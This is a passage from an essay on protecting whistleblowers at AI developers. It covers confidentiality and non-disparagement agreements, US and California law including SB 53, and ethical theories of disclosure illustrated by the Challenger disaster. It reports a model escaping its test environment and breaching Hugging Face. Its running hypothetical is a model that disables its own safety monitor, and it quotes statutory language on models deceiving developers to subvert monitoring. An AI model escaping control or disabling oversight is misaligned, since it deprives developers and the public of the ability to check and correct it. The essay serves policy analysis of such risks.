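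That last point was still largely true two years later. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) applied it to an incident that summer, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They imagined an employee who had foreseen the danger and told a government body, and found it unclear whether existing law would have protected her. California's SB 53 now covers some warnings about catastrophic risk, but many dangerous decisions still break no law.

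The fourth principle is the most contentious. Saunders, who signed the letter, reads the principle as covering all confidential information related to a concern, which by his definition includes trade secrets. In his example, an employee reports a concern anonymously, gets no reply within the 30 days that company policy allows, and then discloses as little as she can to a reporter. The example is persuasive because the company missed its own deadline. The case would be harder if the company replied on time and explained why it thought the risk was small, but failed to convince her. She might think the process had failed, while the company might think she had lost an argument. The letter needs a rule for settling such disagreements, preferably one that lets a third party decide.

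Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, objected that the letter focused on legal protection when its signatories should have been brave enough to discuss the risks themselves. This is a fair challenge to anyone who believes that a catastrophe is near. But it is a poor guide to company policy, because very few people will speak up if doing so means losing most of their savings.

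### What has changed since

OpenAI made its main concession on non-disparagement before the letter appeared. In reply to the letter, it pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, according to The Decoder. Altman sat on the committee until that September. Neither measure gave the signatories the independent outside channel they wanted.

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

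Little is public about the wording of agreements in use in 2025 and 2026, so outsiders mostly have to infer it from how former employees behave. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman in a sworn declaration of lying to employees about how much he had known of the company's practices. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and his accusation is one side's account in a bitter dispute. But former staff are unlikely to have criticised OpenAI so openly if they thought the old clause still bound them.

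Confidentiality agreements have changed less, as far as outsiders can tell. OpenAI accused the three safety employees it dismissed in October 2026 of mishandling sensitive information, not of criticising the company. A developer that gives up its power to forbid criticism can still use confidentiality agreements to keep considerable control over what critics can prove.

### Why companies need secrets

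AI developers have good reasons to keep some information secret, including several that concern safety. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Someone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. Foreign governments and rival companies have reasons to want the weights. In 2024, federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI technology while secretly working with companies in China.

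A safety report that describes how a model found and disabled its monitor could teach an attacker to disable similar monitors. Companies also spend heavily on methods that a competitor could copy quickly. Staff may write more candid memos if they do not expect them to reach the press.

In the LessWrong discussion about Kokotajlo, people who worried about AI risk disagreed over how much of this secrecy was acceptable. One commenter had signed at least three NDAs with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a talk, and thought such agreements entirely reasonable. Another had met many people who shared almost nothing about an organisation because they could not tell what their NDA covered. Both thought secret non-disparagement agreements were much worse. Security concerns do not justify those agreements, because an opinion based on public facts does not help anyone steal a model. They do justify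 a strict rule on weights and attack methods, but they are a weaker reason to keep secret a record of who decided to release a model and what they had been told.

### How far the law lets the promises go

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives whistleblowers immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)). The immunity covers disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers including the secret in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, or refer to a policy that does. An employer that omits the notice cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee who never received it.

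The immunity does not cover a disclosure to a journalist, or a report of a danger that breaks no law. It does not excuse an employee for breaking into files she had no right to open, and it shields her from liability but does not forbid the company to dismiss her. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive is more generous on the first two points. It excuses disclosures that reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" if the person acted to protect the general public interest, and it does not limit them to officials and lawyers.

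The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has a rule that forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting its staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 to settle SEC charges under this rule, Rule 21F-17, over a form that threatened employees with discipline if they discussed internal investigations without permission. The SEC had not identified anyone the form had silenced. It has also applied the rule to privately held companies, so being privately held did not exempt OpenAI.

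In July 2024, "one or more anonymous and confidential" OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC, in a letter written on their behalf, to act on a complaint about the company's agreements, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Whistleblower Network News reports that they claimed the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, then wrote to Altman to ask whether the company had removed the restrictions and how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities. The complaint is only an allegation, but it looks fairly strong because a lifelong ban on criticism with no exception for regulators seems at least as restrictive as KBR's form. However, the rule covers only communications about securities law, and a dangerous model becomes a securities matter mainly when a company has misled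 investors about it.

California limits confidentiality more broadly. Under section 232.5 of its Labor Code, an employer may not require staff to keep quiet about working conditions or punish them for disclosing such information. The section is not intended to permit the disclosure of trade secrets, proprietary information or legally privileged material without the employer's consent, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. CLEL's *Employee Speech Protection*, a comparison of state laws, cites a federal judge who listed lighting, uniforms, breaks and elevator maintenance as working conditions, and legislative papers that mention hours and workplace safety. An engineer could probably say that her team worked 80-hour weeks before a release. The section would probably not cover the failed monitor, because that is a fact about the product, and the company would call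 the result proprietary anyway.

Other California rules limit confidentiality agreements that cover almost everything. Section 1102.5 forbids companies to adopt policies that stop employees from reporting suspected violations of law to the authorities. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they effectively barred a man from working in his field. The court treated the terms as a noncompete agreement, which California voids in most cases. A company that labels everything confidential may therefore get less enforceable protection than a narrower agreement would have given it.

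Federal labour law places a further, less certain limit on these agreements. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against broad non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. The law behind the ruling does not protect supervisors, and the board often changes its position when its membership changes, so Fortune (2023) went too far in expecting the ruling to invalidate such clauses if the courts upheld it.

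### Trade secrets, embarrassing facts and opinions

Much of the confusion about these promises comes from treating everything an insider might say as one kind of information. In the case of the failed monitor, the engineer could reveal the monitor's code, reveal that her manager released the model knowing the monitor had failed, or say that the company releases models too early. The table shows which obligations can restrict each of these, leaving aside statutory exceptions.

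| Content | Duty of loyalty | Trade-secret law | Confidentiality agreement | Non-disparagement agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret: the monitor's code | Yes, even after she leaves | Yes | Yes | Adds little |
| Embarrassing fact: the manager knew | Yes, while it stays confidential, unless it reveals a crime | Usually not | Yes | Yes, if she signed one and it is valid |
| Opinion: the company releases too early | Uncertain while she works there; no after she leaves | No | No, unless it reveals a confidential fact | Yes, if she signed one and it is valid |

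The test result is harder to classify. Courts accept that a failed experiment can be a trade secret, since knowing about it can save a rival from repeating an expensive mistake. A detailed account of how the model beat the monitor might therefore qualify. The bare statement that it did so probably would not, because a rival could do little with it. The company might still suffer badly if customers left, but that harm would come from the public's reaction, not from a competitor's use of the information. It helps to ask whether a competitor would pay for the information even if nobody else ever heard it.

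Confidentiality agreements are the main barrier to disclosing embarrassing facts. Saunders gives the example of a company whose staff openly say in meetings that they do not care whether its systems make fair decisions. Revealing this would teach a competitor nothing about the technology, but an employee who repeated it outside the company would break a typical agreement. A better agreement would strictly protect technical secrets but let staff disclose how the company handles serious risks, at least to a body that can keep the information confidential. The third principle in the Right to Warn letter would also let staff tell the public.

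The more specific an opinion is, the more likely it is to give away a fact. If the engineer writes that she changed her mind about her company's next model last Tuesday, colleagues and competitors may guess that a test went badly. Kokotajlo was still under confidentiality agreements in September 2024 when he told TIME that AI systems were rapidly approaching human-level generality. He could share that general view, but he could not freely show readers any internal evidence he had.

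## When disclosure is morally permitted, and when it is required

A promise of confidentiality gives an employee a moral reason to stay silent, even where no court would enforce it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that people often think whistleblowing needs a justification, which implies that it is wrong unless a stronger reason outweighs that. Philosophers disagree about which reasons are strong enough, and about whether anyone has a duty to speak when doing so may end her career. They have argued mostly about engineers, especially Roger Boisjoly.

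### What Boisjoly knew and whom he told

Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the space shuttle's booster rockets for NASA. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. Early in 1985 he inspected boosters from a cold-weather launch and found that hot gas had leaked past one of the seals. He suspected that cold rubber was too stiff to close the gap in time. In July he wrote a memo warning Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, that a failed joint could kill the crew.

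On the evening of 27 January 1986, with the temperature at the launch site forecast to fall well below freezing, Boisjoly and his colleagues argued in a teleconference against launching the shuttle Challenger the next morning. Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (about 12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight. *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* recounts that NASA managers challenged the analysis and objected that Thiokol was in effect introducing new launch criteria on the eve of a flight. Boisjoly's case was weakened because he could not quantify the danger and gas had also leaked on a warm day. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing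 all seven astronauts.

Boisjoly had raised his objections with his own managers, and NASA's booster managers had heard them too. He did not try to reach the crew, a journalist, or the senior NASA officials who made the final decision. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the disaster, found that those officials had never learned of Thiokol's original advice. Boisjoly gave the commission his memos and testified about the dispute. According to Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7*, people at Thiokol treated him as a traitor, and the company eventually put him on permanent leave for speaking publicly.

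### De George's five conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test in a 1981 article about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the original wording. Engineers and other employees of large companies may go public about the safety of a product if:

1. the harm that the product will do is "serious and considerable";
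2. they have made their concerns known to their superiors; and
3. after getting no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

These three conditions make disclosure permissible. An engineer has an obligation to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. he has documented evidence that would convince "a reasonable, impartial observer" that he is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
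5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

The second and third conditions protect the company, which gets a chance to fix the problem or explain why there isn't one. The fourth and fifth mostly protect the employee, who does not have to give up a career over a suspicion or when speaking out would achieve nothing. Someone who meets the first three conditions but not the others can speak or stay silent without doing wrong.

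TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a more flexible version. The employee only has to use as many internal procedures as is reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. She can rely on evidence that is accessible even if she does not have it herself, and disclosure only has to be likely to prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice.

Under the original wording, Boisjoly had not exhausted the channels, because he never went to Thiokol's board. But he had only a few hours, so under the flexible version he was free to call a reporter that night. It is much harder to argue that he was required to, because NASA's managers had an answer to his evidence and he had no strong reason to think that a reporter could stop a launch overnight. Texas A&M University (2017) asks students discussing the case to remember that a man of his age had little chance of finding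 another job, and that he had a family to support.

The data could have supported a stronger warning than he gave. In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley analysed the earlier flights, including those with no damage to the seals. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. So even in the standard textbook case, a well-founded warning would have been about a probability of disaster, possibly a fairly low one.

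### Davis's objections and the complicity theory

The philosopher Michael Davis (1996) argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that De George's conditions did not fit what we know about real whistleblowers. He objected that De George had treated disclosure as an ordinary duty to prevent harm, which people have when they can help without much sacrifice, but whistleblowers usually sacrifice a great deal. He added that some celebrated disclosures exposed a wrong without preventing any clear injury. He also argued that whistleblowers rarely prevent the harm, so the fifth condition would almost never hold, even in cases where most people think the whistleblower did her duty.

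Davis's alternative starts from the employee's own part in the wrong. Kenyon's *Repercussions and responsibility* paraphrases it as six conditions. The employee knows about the problem because of her involvement in the organisation, and she belongs to it voluntarily. She believes that the organisation is acting wrongly, and that her involvement contributes to a problem that is likely to continue unless she reports it. Both beliefs must be justified and true. If all six conditions hold, she has a duty to disclose, because staying silent would make her complicit.

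Davis tested the theory on Boisjoly's testimony. By then nobody could save the crew, so a duty to prevent harm does not obviously explain why Boisjoly should have volunteered his memos. Complicity explains it if Thiokol was giving the commission a misleading account of work he had helped do. De George's defenders reply that Davis misread the case, and they have a point. Shuttles were going to fly again, and their joints would be similar unless the commission understood what had gone wrong, so Boisjoly still had harm to prevent.

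Davis's theory is harder to apply to the night before the launch. Boisjoly's work would certainly contribute to the flight. Whether he had a duty to go outside the company depends on whether his managers were doing something seriously wrong or making a bad judgement under pressure. Reversing a safety recommendation because the customer disliked it looks closer to wrongdoing, but a decent person in the room could have disagreed.

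The theory fits AI developers fairly well. Suppose a company publishes an account of its safety testing to reassure customers and leaves out the failed monitor. The engineer's work then helps mislead people, whether or not the model hurts anyone. Her duty to correct the account does not depend on how likely a catastrophe is. This is an advantage of the theory, since people disagree about that likelihood.

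However, it has two awkward consequences. The duty applies only to voluntary members, so she can apparently escape it by resigning quietly, which leaves the public no safer. Her beliefs must also be true, so if another team has repaired the monitor without telling her, she never had the duty, even though she had every reason to think she did.

Bouville (2007), in *Whistle-blowing and morality*, doubts that whistleblowing is a duty at all. He argues that calling whistleblowing mandatory is inconsistent with calling whistleblowers heroes, because a hero does more than duty requires. He suggests that anyone inclined to blame an employee for keeping quiet sell everything they themselves own and send the money to starving people, which almost nobody does even though it would save more lives than any whistleblower has.

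Neither argument is decisive. People admire firefighters for carrying out a dangerous duty. And the engineer helped to build the system and may be one of a handful of people who know about the fault, unlike a stranger who could give to charity. But Bouville is right that many ethicists set a standard for others that they would not meet themselves.

Kenyon's proposal deals more directly with the harm a person may suffer for speaking. The safer she is from reprisals, the stronger her duty to speak, and Kenyon considers race, sex and class as well as rank in judging how safe she is. At an AI developer, a famous researcher with savings and several job offers would therefore have a stronger duty than a junior colleague whose visa depends on her job. This seems better than one threshold for everyone, although it puts the strongest duty on senior people, who also have the most reason to identify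 with the company.

### Loyalty, accusation and duties of office

Bok (1980), in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, compares whistleblowing to sounding an alarm. She identifies three elements in it, each with its own obligations: dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation. As a dissenter, the whistleblower should check her facts and ask whether the matter really concerns the public. Because she is being disloyal to colleagues, she should try internal channels first, if there is time. Because she is accusing particular people, she owes them fairness, which usually means giving her name and being honest with herself about her motives.

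The engineer has some control over whether her disclosure involves dissent, a breach of loyalty, or an accusation. If she tells a regulator that the monitor failed, she is mainly dissenting from the decision to release. If she adds that her manager hid the result to meet a deadline, she is accusing him, and she needs evidence about him as well as about the model. Boisjoly's objection on the teleconference was dissent without any breach of loyalty, while his testimony contained all three elements.

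Ronald Duska thinks Bok's second element is an illusion. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, he argues that a company is not the kind of thing anyone can owe loyalty to, so whistleblowing involves no real moral conflict. This goes too far, because even if the engineer owes the company nothing, she has made promises, and colleagues have spoken frankly in front of her because of them.

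De George, Davis and Bok all picture a person acting alone in an emergency. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) compare this view of disclosure as an extraordinary act of conscience with a view of it as an ordinary duty. On the second view, members of an organisation must answer to one another for how they use their positions, and reporting a wrong is part of how the organisation corrects itself. Their book *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* argues that whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty, and that the duty belongs instead to the institution's practices of accountability.

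Boisjoly met that duty when he objected on the call. The managers who heard him failed in their own duty because they did not pass his objection to the officials making the decision. *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) presents the case for building organisations in which people behave ethically, instead of expecting engineers to be moral heroes. NASA later created formal procedures for dissent. The paper also presents the opposing argument that large organisations spread responsibility so thinly that individuals need to be more accountable.

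Critics have also attacked the idea of a duty of office. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* argues that disclosure should remain a last resort, and that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to stop a wrong and therefore in their responsibility for it. The idea is also harder to apply to private companies. Public officials hold their powers on behalf of citizens, so it is natural to say that they must account for how they use them. An engineer at an AI developer gets her position from a company that answers mainly to its owners. She has a duty to report inside the company, but a duty to the public needs some other basis.

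### What a job can excuse and what it can add

Her role is one possible basis. Philosophers use the term role morality for the idea that a job can permit or require acts that would otherwise be wrong. For instance, a defence lawyer may try to make a jury doubt a witness she suspects is telling the truth.

Arthur Applbaum examined the idea in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), partly through the example of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Sanson worked for Louis XVI, then beheaded him and executed people for successive revolutionary governments. He could say that he never killed anyone and merely carried out sentences. Applbaum answered that Sanson still killed people, even if his acts could also be described as carrying out sentences. A role can justify such an act only if the institution behind it is justified in a way that the people it harms could reasonably accept.

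An engineer who keeps a failed monitor confidential is withholding a warning, though her role may still excuse her. A defence lawyer's one-sidedness is acceptable largely because a prosecutor and a judge are there to counter it. Likewise, an engineer's silence is easier to justify when someone else, such as an independent director or a regulator, has the same facts and the power to act on them. If her manager is the only other person who knows, saying that the decision wasn't hers is a weak excuse.

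A protective job can also add duties. If a hotel manager orders a lifeguard to ignore a swimmer in trouble, the lifeguard still has a duty to help, because the swimmer went into the water relying on him. AI developers invite similar reliance when they cite their safety teams as a reason to trust their products. An order to move on to the next project does not end a safety engineer's duty to the people who believed that someone had checked the model.

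The duty that remains after the order is fairly narrow, though. She must not let people go on relying on a protection she knows has failed. She may be able to meet that duty by getting the company to correct its public claims, or by telling a regulator if it refuses. The duty does not imply that she must publish everything she knows, much less that she may block the release herself.

*Ethics and the organizational person*, a 1991 paper, argues that engineers have the same responsibilities as any other employee in a relevantly similar situation. This is compatible with the lifeguard example, since the duty comes from what someone knows and who relies on her, and has little to do with an engineering degree. A company lawyer who read the test result might owe the public nearly as much as an engineer who read it.

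*Whistleblowing and the Bioethicist's Public Obligations* (2014) argues that government employees work for the public, so they face no conflict between employer and public when they disclose a danger. It argues that bioethicists are in a similar position, even at private companies, because they have no obligation to defer to private interests. A safety engineer has a weaker claim to this position because she works under a manager's instructions, but her claim is stronger if the company presents her tests as an independent check.

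### A 2% chance of a very large harm

De George wrote about harm that a product "will" do. An AI engineer can usually point only to harm that a model might do. Suppose she estimates that releasing the model with a broken monitor carries a 2% chance of an accident that kills a million people. The table compares this with a car defect that is almost certain to kill a hundred. Expected deaths are the probability of the accident multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

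| | Car defect | AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | 99% | 2% |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 99 | 20,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 1% | 98% |

The AI release is about 200 times worse in expected deaths, but the car engineer has much better evidence that harm will follow. If the company releases the AI model, there is a 49 in 50 chance that nothing terrible happens and the engineer who warned about it looks foolish. After 34 releases, each with the same independent 2% risk, the chance of no accident would still be about one half. An observer can therefore learn very little from a company's clean record about whether the engineer was right.

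The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing balancing moral courage with moral responsibility* uses a fuller wording of De George's conditions, which requires evidence of a "serious and likely danger". Read strictly, this requirement is too strong for dangers that are serious but unlikely. An employee would never have a duty to disclose a 2% danger, and the word "will" in the first condition puts even her permission to disclose it in doubt. Yet nobody would board an aircraft with a 2% chance of crashing, and an engineer who knew of one would have a strong duty to say so.

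Replacing likelihood with expected harm creates the opposite problem. Suppose her manager puts the risk at 0.1%, and an observer who cannot tell which of them is right gives each estimate equal weight. The observer's figure is 1.05%, or 10,500 expected deaths. Although the two experts' estimates differ twentyfold, the expected harm falls by only about half. But someone with no evidence can imagine a one-in-100,000 chance of a billion deaths and claim 10,000 expected deaths. If large stakes could make up for missing evidence, anyone who imagined a large enough disaster would be entitled to break a promise.

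A better version of the condition would separate the size of the risk from the facts behind it. The engineer should have evidence that the danger is real, and that it is greater than the company has admitted or than the people exposed to it would accept, but she should not have to prove that a catastrophe is likely. She can show an impartial observer the logs in which the model switched off its monitor, and perhaps a public statement in which the company said the monitor worked, even though she cannot show that a million people will die.

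This also helps where experts disagree. Informed people differ so widely about catastrophic AI risk that no single document could convince them all about the overall danger. They could agree much more easily on whether the test was sound and whether the directors heard about it. TU Delft's *The Challenger Launch Decision* tells future engineers that they will regularly have to make decisions without knowing all the relevant details. The same is true of deciding whether to disclose. If several engineers saw the same result and only one is alarmed, she should consider that she may be mistaken.

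Secrecy complicates the fourth condition. The documents that would convince an observer belong to the company, and an employee who copies them may break her contract or the law. TU Delft's version helps because it requires only that the evidence be accessible, so she can leave the documents where they are and tell an investigator what to ask for. Journalists and the public cannot demand the documents, so a public warning without them may persuade nobody, in which case the fifth condition fails. Telling a regulator with the power to obtain records avoids both problems. For AI staff, a duty to tell a regulator should therefore arise sooner than a duty to tell the press.

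The requirement to exhaust internal channels gives the company some control over when disclosure becomes permissible. If it adds another stage of review, the engineer may still be waiting for an answer when the model goes on sale. How long she should wait depends on whether the company can undo the release. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so she has reason to disclose sooner if it plans to publish the weights.

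The fifth condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose her disclosure has a one-in-four chance of making the company repair the monitor, and the repair removes the danger. She would prevent 5,000 deaths in expectation, but a one-in-four chance is hardly strong evidence of success. A competitor might also release a similar model a month later. A one-in-four chance seems enough to oblige her to send a confidential report that would take her an afternoon. It is much less clear that she must give up her career for it. Applied this way, De George's conditions would often permit AI staff to disclose a serious danger and would seldom require them to do it publicly.

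### Codes of ethics without a licence

Engineers have tried to settle some of these questions in advance by writing codes. The American National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) tells its members to hold public safety, health and welfare "paramount". They must also be faithful agents of their employers, but Bouville notes that writers on engineering ethics typically rank the duty to the public higher. Under the NSPE code, an engineer whose judgement is overruled when life or property is in danger must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* cites the priority of public safety over client confidentiality as an example of how codes rank obligations.

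The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing, comes closest to having a code for AI engineers. Its 2018 code obliges members to report signs of risks that might cause harm, and says whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act. It also warns that careless reporting can do harm. The ACM lets members judge when whistleblowing is necessary, and the most it can do to those who break the code is end their membership.

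Nobody needs a licence or ACM membership to train or test an AI model. The body that writes America's engineering exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 because so few people took it. Without licensing, AI engineers have less protection as well as less professional discipline. A licensed civil engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe bridge can tell her manager that signing would put her licence at risk, while her counterpart at an AI developer can say only that she thinks it would be wrong. AI engineers also have no body comparable to Britain's Engineering Council. Its *Guidance on Whistleblowing for engineers and technicians* (2025) explains engineers' professional duty and where they can get advice. The council's policy also sets expectations for professional institutions on reporting and on supporting people who report.

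Many engineers in American industry have no licence either, because state laws exempt them, so the contrast is easy to exaggerate. *Engineering Ethics* points out that the great majority of engineers are employees of large organisations, where they do not easily acquire authority. They profess their commitment to the public through professional societies, and in daily work they must keep it mostly for reasons other than the threat of losing a licence.

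Davis offered an account of that force in an earlier essay, *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), which discusses Lund's change of hats. He described a code as a convention among professionals. An engineer who resists her manager alone can expect him to find someone more compliant. If engineers generally expect one another to put safety first, the manager will have trouble replacing her, and each engineer can refuse at less risk. Lund's colleagues could reasonably have expected him to decide as an engineer, because he held his post as one.

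An agreement among colleagues can work without any enforcement. If the members of a safety team agree in writing not to sign any report that leaves out a failed test, a manager who wants to omit a failure has to persuade the whole team, and anyone who gives in has to explain it to the others. The rule has to be specific, because colleagues cannot predict from a general promise to avoid harm what the others will do on the day before a release. It also has to survive staff turnover, and it would probably not last long at a company that promoted people who ignored it.

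## Which disclosures the law protects

An agreement among colleagues may make an engineer harder to replace, but it gives her no claim if the company dismisses her anyway. She has a claim only if a statute covers her disclosure. These statutes differ on who may report, what they may report, to whom, and what they can recover if the employer punishes them. Even a true and serious warning can go unprotected if the statute doesn't cover her job or the office she reported to.

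### California's general rule

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of law, even if they turn out to be wrong. The section, as published by FindLaw, also bars employers from punishing an employee for refusing to take part in something illegal, for a report she made in an earlier job, or because a family member reported something. The family rule matters around San Francisco, where spouses often both work in AI, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

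The section does not cover dangers that break no rule. It also does not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses and to run safety evaluations.

### What SB 53 adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, protects some warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken. The act took effect in January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting that their activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from a catastrophic risk, or for reporting a breach of the act's transparency rules.

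The protection depends on three definitions in FindLaw's text of section 1107:

- A covered employee is "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".
- A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the company's work on a model will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from "a single incident". In that incident the model must give "expert-level assistance" with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or commit certain acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Those acts are cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
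- A critical safety incident is any of four events. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death, injury or property loss results. A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The company loses control of a model, causing death or injury. Or a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior".

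The definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangers from the federal government's lawful activities and from information that people could easily find elsewhere. It also excludes harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model did not contribute materially.

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who reports a danger, even if no harm has occurred yet. The definition of an incident helps determine which employees are covered, but it does not limit what they may report. San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom that investigated the law's passage, missed this distinction when it wrote that employees are mostly unprotected until someone has been hurt.

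The engineer whose model switched off its monitor is very probably a covered employee, because she tests for this kind of failure. She can report the danger if she has reasonable cause to think the model could escape control and hurt more than 50 people. The switch-off itself might not be a critical safety incident. It falls under an exception if she had set up the test to see whether the model would attack its monitor. If the model did it unprompted during a test of something else, the company might have to report an incident to the state, provided the model used deceptive methods and the catastrophic risk had materially increased.

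It is much less clear which of her colleagues the law covers. LawAI points out that anyone working on information security is arguably responsible for the risk of stolen weights, so a broad reading could cover a substantial share of the company. A narrow reading would cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risk. LawAI expects that most people in safety-related work are covered, but no one can be sure until a court decides, and an employee has to decide whether to disclose before then.

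### A threshold on the size of the harm

Suppose an engineer concludes from tests that one model will almost certainly escape its operator's control and kill 40 people. A colleague concludes that another model has a small chance of escaping and killing 1,000.

| | Near-certain harm | Small chance of a larger harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 95% | 3% |
| Deaths if it happens | 40 | 1,000 |
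| Expected deaths | 38 | 30 |
| More than 50 people in one incident | No | Yes |
| Catastrophic risk under SB 53 | No, unless other losses pass the threshold | Yes, if a 3% chance is foreseeable and material |

Only the second danger clearly qualifies, even though the first model is expected to kill more people and the evidence against it is much better. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so the first would qualify if the accident also seriously injured 11 others. It would also qualify if the accident destroyed more than $1 billion worth of property. An engineer can rarely forecast casualties that precisely.

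SB 53 sets no minimum probability. A court would probably accept a 3% chance of 1,000 deaths as material and reject a one-in-a-billion chance, but it is unclear where between them the cutoff lies. The law therefore suits an engineer who fears a rare disaster better than one who has found a smaller but more likely danger. De George's conditions have the opposite problem, since they fit likely harms best.

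LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths apparently does not justify a report, whereas New York protects warnings of significant harm to even one person. It also criticises the single-incident requirement, because a model could kill hundreds of people separately over several months. Crimes that a human directs the model to commit do not count either, however large, unless they involve one of the listed weapons. If a criminal gang used a model to shut down a hospital network, the resulting deaths might fall outside the definition because people directed the model.

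An employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief and does not have to prove that the disaster would happen. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy was therefore too pessimistic when she told San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. The legal researcher Luskin (2025) makes a better version of the complaint in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, which is that companies litigate over qualifying words and this definition has many of them. An employee might eventually win an argument about what "material" means, but the prospect of arguing it in court could keep her quiet.

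An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors who blew the whistle, but legislators removed contractors while narrowing the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the limits. He told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that companies worried about their trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes.

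The law protects reports to officials and to people inside the company. Worries about secrecy would be reasonable if it also protected leaks to newspapers, but it does not. According to the committee's analysis, whistleblower reports to the Attorney General are also exempt from California's public records law. A contractor's report to that office would therefore put a trade secret at little extra risk, so secrecy does not justify leaving contractors out.

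### What other employees may report

LawAI argues that any employee, covered or not, may report a breach of SB 53 itself, because such a breach violates state law and section 1102.5 protects anyone who reports a violation of state law. The argument is sound, since section 1107.1, as FindLaw reproduces it, expressly preserves the right of employees who are not covered to report violations of the transparency rules.

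Those rules cover a good deal that an employee could report. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including their affiliates', must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases the model. It must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

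Suppose someone in marketing reads the results of the failed test and then sees the company announce that its monitors worked throughout testing. SB 53 probably does not protect her if she reports the danger, because assessing danger is not her job, but section 1102.5 does protect her if she reports the announcement as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

This route covers many of the worst cases, because a company that takes a reckless risk will often have broken its own framework or misdescribed what it did. However, each company writes its own framework, and according to the committee's analysis, the law sets no particular standards for its content, so staff have less to report when the framework is vague. If a company promises only to "consider" test results before release, a manager who considers a failed test and releases the model anyway has kept the promise.

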